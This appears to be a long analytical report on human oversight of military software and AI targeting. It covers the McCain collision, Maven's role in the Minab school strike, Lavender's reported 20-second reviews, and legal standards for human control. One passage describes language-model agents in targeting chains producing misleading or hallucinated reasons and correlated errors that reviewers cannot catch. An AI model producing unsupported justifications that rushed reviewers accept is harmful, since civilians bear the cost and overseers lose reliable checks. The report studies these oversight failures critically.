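The captain used backup mode because he had been unable to understand some of the automatic functions during sea trials and had grown used to running the ship without them. But backup mode removed built-in safeguards. Other operators told the Navy that they regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid changing the rudder by accident, and that they ignored fault warnings because the displays were hard to interpret. These habits were workarounds for a design that did not suit its users, and they made the ship more dangerous.

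The Navy announced the contract for the system in 2008. The people who modernised it never consulted the Navy's own human-factors specialists. After the collision, the Navy surveyed its crews and found that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. It dismissed the ship's top officers and later decided to simplify the touch screens and restore physical throttles.

The design was one of several causes. The sailors on the bridge were also acutely tired and had too little training on the system, and the technical documentation was poor. A rested crew who understood backup mode might well have avoided the tanker. Even so, crews already knew many of the facts that the investigators gathered, and someone could have collected those facts years earlier by asking them.

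### When users cannot reach the developers

Ding uses the McCain and Vincennes cases and the Patriot shootdowns to support what he calls software development lifecycle theory, which holds that accidents become more likely when developers hear from operators only at the end of a project. He thinks normal-accident and high-reliability theory start too late, because they deal with how armed forces run a system after its designers have made the important choices. According to research he cites on military aviation mishaps, 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions are made while developers are forming the basic concept.

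In this theory, missing feedback causes harm in three ways. Developers who don't know how people will work produce confusing controls. They also fail to foresee how units will use the system, so a fault like the one in Patriot's clock stays hidden. And by the time operators point out a problem, the design is too far along to change. Hawley told Ding about an early Patriot console so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings." The Army had already spent the money and fielded the console anyway.

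Hawley's "irreversible waterfall" is the same problem in procurement. Moving in one direction from requirements to fielding makes more sense for hardware, where engineers can predict most of the ways a part will fail and changing a finished product is expensive. Software fails in less predictable ways, many of which depend on what its users do.

The waterfall model also suits influential people. Established contractors hold profitable contracts written around it, and many procurement officials have never used anything else. Ding reports that some Defense Department project managers believe strict requirements make systems safer. Strict requirements can help when they specify the property that matters, such as a rule that no missile may launch without power to its destruct mechanism, but they cannot be relied on to cover uses that their writers never imagined.

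For contrast, Ding describes the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The U.S. Air Force planned 2,627 flights with software from Kessel Run, its in-house unit that develops software in short cycles with constant user feedback. When the growing number of flights overloaded the tool and it began to fail, the developers made several fixes within 12 hours. They tested each change on a separate copy of the system first, while liaison officers passed on what the planners needed. An earlier project to modernise such software, begun in 2006, had hardly involved its users after a decade.

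The evidence for the theory is suggestive but not conclusive. Ding chose three accidents and found that each involved a system developed with the waterfall method, but so were most American weapons of that period, including those with good safety records. He would need to compare accident rates for systems developed in both ways to show that the method raises the risk. Kessel Run succeeded on one mission, and Ding acknowledges that a mistake there would have stranded a plane rather than shot one down. He also doubts that continuous releases would suit nuclear command and control.

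His account of the mechanism is more convincing than the pattern. In each accident he can point to something that operators knew or could have told the developers, and to the arrangement that kept the developers from learning it in time. He may be too hard on the Navy's remedy for the McCain, though. He sees no evidence that users will have a say in the redesign, but the crews had asked for the physical throttles it includes.

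### Releasing software faster than people can test it

If slow feedback causes accidents, delivering software faster should help. The Pentagon has been moving towards faster delivery for years, and its latest step concerns AI-generated code. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. It encourages the department's organisations to use AI in writing software, but they must treat the resulting code as "unverified input" and put it through the same reviews and security tests as human-written code. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to safety or security. Developers remain accountable for the code and must record the models and main datasets they used.

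These conditions are sensible, but they do not add testers. The effect of faster releases depends on how much testing each release gets and how quickly users notice what the tests missed. Suppose a year's changes to a system contain ten serious faults, whatever the release schedule. Suppose also that a full trial with crews catches nine faults in ten, automated tests alone catch half, and the testers can run four full trials a year. With quarterly releases, every release would get a full trial and one fault would reach the units. With weekly releases, 48 of the 52 would get only automated tests, and between four and five faults would reach the units.

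But the weekly schedule also delivers corrections sooner. Suppose that, once somebody notices a fault, correcting it takes one week under the weekly schedule and 13 weeks under the quarterly one. The table shows the number of faults multiplied by the weeks each remains in service.

| Time before a unit notices a fault | Quarterly releases (fault-weeks) | Weekly releases (fault-weeks) |
|---|---|---|
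| None | 13 | 5 |
| 2 weeks | 15 | 14 |
| 26 weeks | 39 | 127 |

In this example, weekly releases are better if units notice faults within about two weeks, and much worse if units take half a year to notice them. The planners in Kabul could see at once that their tool was failing. But a Patriot battery may go years without firing at an enemy, so a fault in its engagement logic could go unnoticed until a war. Frequent releases therefore suit planning and display software far better than the code that decides when to fire, unless exercises and planned tests reveal faults nearly as fast as daily use.

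Testers could also use AI to write more tests. The 2024 manual already calls for them to automate as much as possible, and a coding model can write hundreds of test cases in the time a person takes to write a few. If the same model writes both the code and the tests, however, both may contain the same misreading of a requirement, and the faulty code will pass. A person who derived the tests from the commander's purpose, without looking at the code, would be more likely to find the mistake.

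The rule that a person must approve safety-critical changes has two weaknesses. A reviewer who has approved several hundred correct changes in a row may stop looking closely, much like an operator watching a reliable machine. The rule also depends on someone first recognising that a change is critical to safety. If Skeel's account of Dhahran is right, the change that let Patriot's clock error build up was a more accurate way of converting the time, which a reviewer might well have classed as a routine improvement.

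## Reviewing AI targeting recommendations at speed

An operator who approves targets proposed by software can stop looking closely, much as a reviewer of code changes can. The danger is that the operator approves a target without checking it, whereas a Patriot crew in automatic mode may fail to veto an engagement.

A careless approval is hard to detect afterwards because it leaves the same name and time in the record as a careful one. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a hearing in Washington that the "approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). An investigator would also need to know which evidence the reviewer opened, for how long, and how often the unit rejected recommendations. If a unit has rejected none of its last thousand recommendations, its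 commander should check whether reviewers are reading them.

### What a check requires

Suppose the software recommends striking a building because it is an enemy headquarters. The reviewer needs evidence that is independent of the record behind that recommendation. If the software, the map and the target folder all take the label "headquarters" from one database, they match only because they repeat the same entry. A recent photograph is worth checking because it could show that the entry is wrong.

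The reviewer also needs the date of each piece of evidence. An hour-old sighting of a tank column may already be useless, while a ten-year-old record of a bunker can still be right if somebody has confirmed that its use has not changed. The date should show when someone last looked at the place, not when a computer last updated the file, which may be much later.

Checking for civilians is a separate task from identifying the target, because a correctly identified headquarters may have families living next door. American civilian-harm specialists map the civilian surroundings, assess who is likely to be there and work out less dangerous ways to strike, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times.

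All this takes time. Reading a note takes a minute or two, while obtaining a new image can take hours or days. The reviewer must also have the authority to hold a target back until the evidence arrives. If reviewers may reject a target only when they can prove a mistake, they will always have to approve targets that nobody has recent information about.

### Forty-five seconds each

In a hypothetical case, a reviewer who receives 80 recommendations an hour has 45 seconds for each. If 5 percent of the recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who catches half of the errors misses 25 in every 1,000 recommendations.

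A commander could add reviewers to share the queue, slow the flow, or have analysts correct records before the software uses them. The benefit of extra time depends on what the reviewer can see. In the middle column of the table, a reviewer who looks long enough can see every error, and finds half of the remaining errors in each further 45 seconds. In the last column, 20 of the 50 errors come from outdated records, and the reviewer has only those same records to check against. Of the other 30, the reviewer catches 25 in the first 45 seconds and the same share of the rest in each further 45.

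| Change | Errors that pass if all are visible | Errors that pass if 20 are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 |
| Two reviewers share the queue (90 seconds each) | 12.5 | 21 |
| One reviewer, flow cut to 40 an hour (90 seconds each) | 12.5 | 21 |
| Four reviewers share the queue (3 minutes each) | 3 | 20 |
| Analysts correct half of all the errors beforehand | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Adding reviewers helps a great deal when they miss errors only because they are rushed, but when the records are at fault, even a hundred reviewers could not bring the number of missed errors below 20. Both columns start at 25, so a commander who knows only how many errors passed cannot tell which remedy is needed. Someone has to examine the errors and find out why the reviewer missed them.

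Slowing the flow is as effective per 1,000 recommendations as adding a reviewer and requires no extra staff, but the force also attacks genuine targets at half the rate. That matters a good deal for missile launchers about to fire and much less for buildings. A delay can also allow new photographs to arrive, which would reveal some of the hidden errors.

Even without any of these changes, the reviewer could catch more errors by spending more time on the recommendations most likely to be wrong. Suppose again that all the errors are visible, and that 200 of the 1,000 recommendations rest on old evidence and contain 40 of the 50 errors. If the reviewer spends three minutes on each of those and about 11 seconds on each of the others, the total time is the same and only 11 errors pass. This works better than doubling the staff, but the software has to show the age of the evidence, and the unit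 has to act on that information.

The table probably overstates the benefit of the last remedy. The experiments on automation bias suggest that reviewers check less carefully when they see fewer errors, so correcting the records could lower the share of errors they catch.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, is the central software in American targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to help analysts who spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video. Computer-vision models searched the video and alerted the analysts to anything of interest. The system now combines data from more than 150 sources. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes a Palantir video in which the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, showed how the software identifies possible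 targets and passes them into a workflow for military leaders to consider. People previously moved such detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

The United States used Maven throughout its 2026 war with Iran. Most of the figures for what Maven achieved come from people who run or promote it. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Later in the statement, he said the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours. The two claims may describe different steps, but he does not say which steps take seconds, and he gives no error rate. He was also arguing for extending such tools to more than three million users.

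Other accounts are less dramatic. Officials involved in a Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits the system with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. One person reviewing 1,000 targets without a break for 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each. Many people share the work, and staff prepared the first day's list in advance, so 86 seconds is not an estimate of the actual time per target. If each target needed an hour of review, a force would need about 42 people working without a break to review 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

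The targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq had about 2,000 people. In May 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies Maven's imagery analysis, said that a team of 20 Maven users in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had matched or exceeded that cell's performance (Breaking Defense, 2025). The comparison goes back to CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a Georgetown study of the exercises in which the corps developed the system. The ultimate goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to the study as quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. At that rate, a commander deciding alone would have less than four seconds per decision, and 20 people sharing the decisions equally would have 72 seconds for each.

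Comparing output per person does not show how many of either team's targets were right. Much of the labor saved may be unnecessary work, such as copying coordinates from one screen to another. But people who handle a file by hand can also notice something odd in it, so a force that removes those steps has to give people another chance to notice.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known claim about reviews lasting seconds concerns Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli military used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures as targets, and one called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an article about Lavender in +972 Magazine. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* includes the article among its documents for the record. Unnamed Israeli intelligence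 officers told Abraham that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although the military knew that the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

The Israeli military disputed this. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Reviewers could have routinely approved targets in 20 seconds despite that rule, so the denial does not settle what they did. Records of how long they spent and how many people they rejected could settle it.

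If Abraham's sources are right, the content of the check was a bigger problem than its length. Confirming that a target is a man catches cases where the system has marked a woman, but it can't identify a man wrongly marked as a militant, however long the reviewer spends on it. Abraham's figure also applies only to Lavender, and would be a poor guide to how staff reviewed buildings that the Gospel proposed.

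### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Counts of the dead differ. The local prosecutor's final toll was 156. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, lists them as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Amnesty International gives the same total and number of children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers died, while Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead in total. The prosecutor's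 count is the most detailed, and Bloomberg's is close to it.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. In October 2026, senior officials intended to hold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. But people familiar with the work said it had been nearly complete for months. Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg and CNN.

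The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Guard Corps facility.

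Some records in the targeting systems carried warnings that they were out of date and needed review. Three people told CNN that senior commanders had approved some strikes despite the warnings. Two of them said that commanders did so for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), citing the same CNN report, says that analysts had updated the records of mobile and more dangerous targets first. That order makes sense when the doubt is about a target's location, since a building doesn't move, but a building's use can change, and this one's had changed years before the strike.

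The age of the photographs is less clear. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports a New York Times finding that targeting staff relied on images about seven years old, which did not show the school. Images from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch, so either the staff had older images or nobody recognised what was in the ones they had.

No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Such reviews were not compulsory, but they had become routine. Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, from ten people to one, and planners had also decided to leave the specialists out. A review might not have saved the school, but evidence that the site was a school was not hard to find. Reuters found that it had its own website and was active on social media.

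United Nations investigators concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. They saw reasonable grounds to regard the strike as a war crime. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and a senior administration official told Bloomberg that it "does not target civilians".

### What AI contributed at Minab

AI's role is only partly established. Stanley's testimony confirms that the campaign as a whole used AI-enabled targeting. According to officials involved in the inquiry, the Minab site was entered into Maven with its wrong label and came out among the targets recommended for the first day. They also say that some Central Command staff relied too much on the software and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no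 evidence that its software was at fault.

The mistake behind the Minab school strike was already in a database entry years before the war, and staff working more slowly from the same entry could have chosen the same building. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that nobody has shown that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. There is also no evidence that an algorithm misidentified the school as a barracks in an image.

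But software can contribute to an error without malfunctioning. The officials say that the order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets, and that Maven made a list of that size feasible. A staff that needed hours for each batch of targets would have had to shorten the list or start earlier, and either would have given someone more chance to ask about a warning on an old record. The staff who expected Maven to catch outdated information were relying on a check it was not doing.

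Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions have already caught some anomalies. They are useful, but they also give staff a reason to rely on Maven more. Staff will need to know which databases the functions search, because they can't find a note in a system they can't access.

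### The September 2026 hearing

Five witnesses, none from the Pentagon, testified before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, on 16 September 2026. All worried that recommendations may arrive faster than people can verify them. Mysyshyn said that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and doubted that a person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA argued that such speeds make it hard to establish whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike.

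Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate should focus on whether a system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular setting, and whether anyone can audit it later, rather than on how autonomous it is. A small change in input may make a statistical system give a very different answer, and investigators may be unable to reconstruct why.

The commission opened the hearing with a story from Kirkuk in 2004. An American squad leader, Nick Ellison, came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic in one man's eyes and told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. The story shows the value of pausing, but it is a weak argument against targeting software, because planners who choose buildings from a headquarters in Florida can't see the faces of the people there, with or without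 the software.

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked how far the Pentagon collects data on whether its thousands of strikes hit what it intended. If 1 percent of 13,000 targets were wrong, that would be 130 mistakes, and a force that does not look for mistakes cannot know whether the rate is 1 percent or 5 percent. A review released in May by the Pentagon's inspector general found that funding for a platform to manage civilian-harm data had ended and that staff had left or moved to other work. Feldstein also warned against blaming AI for every problem. AI can detect changes in imagery, for instance, and a program that compared pictures of Minab from 2013 and 2018 might have flagged the new wall.

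The Pentagon had answered such criticism before the hearing. In a June statement carried by NDTV, an official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that "commanders remain in charge of every decision". Hegseth had earlier told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions", and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has also said that people keep the final authority.

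This is a good answer to anyone who thinks software is launching missiles on its own, but the witnesses were asking whether the person in charge has the time and evidence to decide well. If CNN's sources are right, the Minab strike fits the Pentagon's description, because commanders were in charge, but they approved strikes despite warnings about old records.

War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* accepts that armed forces cannot keep overseeing targets in their present way at machine speed, and argues that they should redesign that oversight. It proposes that allied governments agree in advance which judgements stay with people, and use the same AI technology to improve the checks. Such an agreement would not ensure that people have enough time, because a government could leave a judgement with a person and still allow only 86 seconds for it.

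### Language models and chains of agents

Maven's original models marked objects in video, while language models also summarise reports and write reasons. Sources familiar with American operations told CNN that Anthropic's Claude had sifted data to flag potential targets in Iran. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 with them, according to GZERO Media (2026). She adds that people are becoming less able to verify or cross-check as the process speeds up.

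A model's written reasons for a recommendation can help a reviewer, but they can also mislead. Suppose a database entry from 2013 reads "naval compound". A model might turn it into "The site is a naval facility that supports operations in the strait, and its location beside the base is consistent with this role." This sentence seems to offer two pieces of evidence, but it contains only one and omits the date. A reviewer with 45 seconds will probably read the sentence and not the entry. A better display would show each statement's source and the date someone last confirmed it.

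A model can also invent a fact. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, warns that a partly hallucinated assessment could feed into a recommendation that someone approves within seconds. She offers this as a possibility and cites no strike in which it happened.

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps and can hand work to one another. In June 2026 Stanley announced that the Pentagon was building a network of them to give commanders information faster, with human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision". He had testified in May that the department was already using more than 60,000 agents. The uses he mentions include searching federal law and giving guidance on the law of armed conflict, so the total doesn't show how many agents work on targeting. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) predicts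 that armed forces will adopt agents over the next few years for work ranging from logistics to offensive cyber operations.

Errors accumulate along a chain of agents. In a chain of five, one might find an object in an image, another match it to a database, and the others estimate the number of civilians nearby, choose a weapon and write the summary. If each is right 98 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all five will be right in 0.98⁵, or about 90 percent, of cases. About 96 of every 1,000 summaries would contain at least one error, even though each agent would look excellent when tested alone.

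Related mistakes are less frequent but harder to catch. If the second agent labels a school as a barracks, the next estimates few civilians because a barracks would house soldiers, the weapon is suited to a barracks, and the summary is coherent. A reviewer who looks for contradictions will find none, and neither will a checking agent that reads the same database. The checking agent would do better to start from recent images without seeing the label, as a Patriot operator can when practising identification.

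The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, anticipates AI that initiates actions while people monitor it. Actions would then go ahead unless a reviewer vetoed them, instead of waiting for approval. At 80 actions an hour, a reviewer who spent five minutes investigating one would let six others go ahead unexamined.

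## What rules and contracts require of human oversight

Whether a reviewer may let six actions go ahead while investigating a seventh depends on what the rules require. The phrases "positive human control", "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "meaningful human control" dominate the rules and the arguments about them. They would require quite different things of the same officer, even though they sound alike.

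### One officer under three standards

Imagine a Patriot officer six hours into a night watch. The battery is in automatic mode because the commander expects ballistic missiles, and friendly aircraft are due back before dawn. The computer labels a new track a ballistic missile, and the battery will fire in 40 seconds unless the officer stops it.

American air-defence units must keep such a battery under "positive human control", a term that Hawley complains nobody has clearly defined. An officer can satisfy the loosest reading by sitting within reach of the override buttons. Hawley and two colleagues proposed a stricter reading in 2006, which requires the officer to reason about the launch, for instance by checking the track's history and whether another radar also shows it.

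An officer dozing at the console might satisfy the loose reading. The strict reading may be too demanding, since 40 seconds allows one or two checks on a single track and none when ten arrive together. A crew that followed it literally would have to abandon automatic mode during a saturation attack, when they need that mode most.

The second phrase comes from the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which requires that such systems "be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This puts the duty mainly on the people who design and approve the weapon. People on duty are covered by another requirement, which a department summary describes as an obligation to authorise, direct or operate such weapons "with appropriate care".

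The directive therefore requires that the officer on the night watch have the displays, controls and training to exercise judgement, and that the officer take care, but it does not clearly require a judgement about each track.

Critics object that "appropriate" does not set a fixed level. A 2018 government white paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, calls it "a flexible term". Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the requirement as lacking a clear definition. Flexibility is reasonable because a missile a minute away calls for less deliberation than an ammunition depot that will still be there next week. But unless somebody states the level required for a particular weapon, nobody can show that a crew fell short of it.

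Meaningful human control is the most demanding standard for the officer. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, write that being formally "in the loop" is not enough. The person must be able to follow and understand the system's behaviour as it happens, intervene if it goes wrong, and answer for the result. Our officer would need to see why the computer chose its label, to have followed the air picture for six hours, and to have had enough influence over events for blame to be fair. Many officers would fail this standard because long watches weaken attention. Wood complains that, if applied to every launch, the standard could also rule out missile defences that few people oppose.

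In the 2018 account that Wood disputes, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven look at the whole arrangement of people and machines, not just the officer. They set two conditions. *Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and recognise their own responsibility for its effects.

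If the commander's reasons include sparing returning aircraft, tracking fails when the crew and battery together would fire at a friendly jet that flies like a missile, as happened with the Tornado. Tracking still fails if the officer is alert but has no way to tell the jet from a missile.

The F/A-18 shootdown illustrates a different weakness in tracing. The officer who ordered the launchers to ready did not have the result in mind, but some engineer presumably knew what a ready launcher would do in automatic mode. If that engineer's understanding is enough, someone who never went to Iraq could largely satisfy the tracing condition. Tracking is more useful to an inspector, who can change a fact that should matter, such as the reply to an identification query, and see whether the outcome changes.

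### The trouble with "in the loop"

Officials often avoid all three standards and simply say that a human is in the loop. DiNapoli (2026), a U.S. Army lawyer, argues in the Georgetown law journal article *The End of the Loop* that the Pentagon should stop judging AI this way.

His first complaint is that whether a person is in or on the loop depends on which process the loop is taken to cover. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process includes steering and switching the system on, but on the loop if it covers only the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. The same Patriot battery can also be described either way. Its officer is on the loop if the process is a single launch in automatic mode, but in the loop if it is the whole watch, including the choice of mode and launch zones.

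DiNapoli also points out that the phrase sets no minimum for the quality of the person's involvement. Its focus on one moment leaves out the people who acted earlier and encourages policymakers to "slap a human in". He thinks it poorly describes the relationship between people and complex machines. He would replace it with meaningful human control, which a force can establish by various means at different stages of development and use. He believes the Pentagon already applies something like this standard to targeting, but in a disjointed form.

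DiNapoli's criticism of the loop is convincing. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a report NDTV carried, that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The value of that assurance depends on who decides which decisions are critical. But "meaningful" also sets no minimum without a test. DiNapoli offers a baseline test, and any rule that adopted his phrase would need one.

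### The doctrine and the memorandum

The targeting doctrine the Pentagon approved in April 2026 describes current practice as a human initiating actions, and predicts a shift to AI initiating them "with human monitoring". This prediction appears in a chapter on the future of targeting, so it is not permission to fire. According to NDTV, the document adds that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

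Under the same doctrine, the armed forces are to avoid relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and commanders are responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them. The Pentagon has not released the text, although it is unclassified, and the latest public edition dates from 2018.

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires him to review it every year. The memorandum mainly aims to speed up the adoption of AI, but several provisions concern oversight. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and to correct it when necessary. It also requires standard methods of testing and verification within 120 days, and a training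 curriculum on what AI can and cannot do.

The definition of controllability is better than "in the loop" because it includes outcomes. A unit that never learns what its strikes hit could not claim to monitor outcomes. But the definition does not specify who must monitor or how soon correction must come. A Patriot crew that can stop a launch and a software office that can issue a patch next month both have some ability to correct the system.

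The memorandum also rescinds its 2024 predecessor "and associated guidance". According to DiNapoli, the framework that accompanied the 2024 memorandum forbade agencies to use AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The rescission appears to cover this prohibition, although other policies may preserve it.

### Has the new directive appeared?

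The 90 days ran out on 3 September. That week, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* treated the update as still to come. By early December there was no public report that the Pentagon had issued it, so the 2023 text remains the latest known version.

That text requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, realistic developmental and operational testing, and training, doctrine and procedures for each system. It runs to 24 pages, up from 15 in the original. Breaking Defense reported at the time that it added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

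In a letter a week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) told Hegseth that a rapid update could put American and allied troops at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce that risk if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing, or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. His fear is reasonable, since testing takes time and the memorandum calls for speed. But nobody outside the government is known to have seen a revised text, and a revision could also make the requirements more precise.

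The officials writing the revision will also have to decide what counts as a weapon. The 2023 directive excludes systems that are "not weapon systems", which seems to leave out software that only recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring programs like Maven closer to the rules that cover Patriot. Officials would still have to exclude some software, because much ordinary software contributes to a target list, and a review of all of it would soon become a formality.

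Continuous monitoring is less firmly established than testing. A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six principles for responsible AI, including verification and real-time monitoring. GAO asked officials on ten of more than 300 AI projects how they were applying the principles. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not align with the principles. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. But if the officials building a system don't know whether anyone will monitor it, its eventual users probably don't either.

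The principles are not binding. GAO's Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, described them to the broadcaster as "a memo".

Congress may put more of this into law. A Senate panel has approved rules that keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add specific requirements. According to Arms Control Today, systems would have to let human operators supervise them and intervene in or end an engagement, include fail-safes that allow manual control, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind target selection. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the defence bill would also bar the use of AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, but did not explain what that judgement would look like.

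### A command that would buy, test and use

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the armed forces' scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the team setting it up aims for a first operating capability by 1 October 2027 and plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

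The command is still only a plan. The president can create it and notify Congress, but the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Support in Congress looked "tenuous" in December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Without waiting for the command, the Army issued its own guidance on 1 October to speed up the fielding of autonomous weapons and vehicles by fiscal year 2028.

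The plan could help oversight by putting developers in direct contact with the troops who use their machines. Ding's cases suggest that the lack of such contact let faults reach the field. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a letter in which the project's two leaders promise that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems expand and which they cut.

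But when a rare fault is discovered in combat, people may already have died. Patriot's two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 would have counted against it, but they killed three airmen. A Senate version of the command would also have authority over operational testing, so one organisation could buy a system, test it and depend on it. Someone outside that organisation would need the power to fail a system that its commander wanted, and the Pentagon office best placed to insist on this has lost half its staff.

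### Treaties and declarations

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits well enough to make informed judgements. The declaration names automation bias as a risk this training should reduce. States should also be able to detect unintended behaviour and to disengage or deactivate a system that shows it.

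The declaration is not legally binding and sets no measure of success. A state could satisfy the training provision with a single afternoon slide presentation. The West Point results give little reason to expect such training to help much, since the cadets' knowledge of AI did not predict who would follow its wrong advice. The declaration also does not limit how long one person may watch a screen.

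Any binding rules will probably come through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons but left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

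The conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November without changing that. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest.

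About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The treaty has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single objection can block a new rule. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

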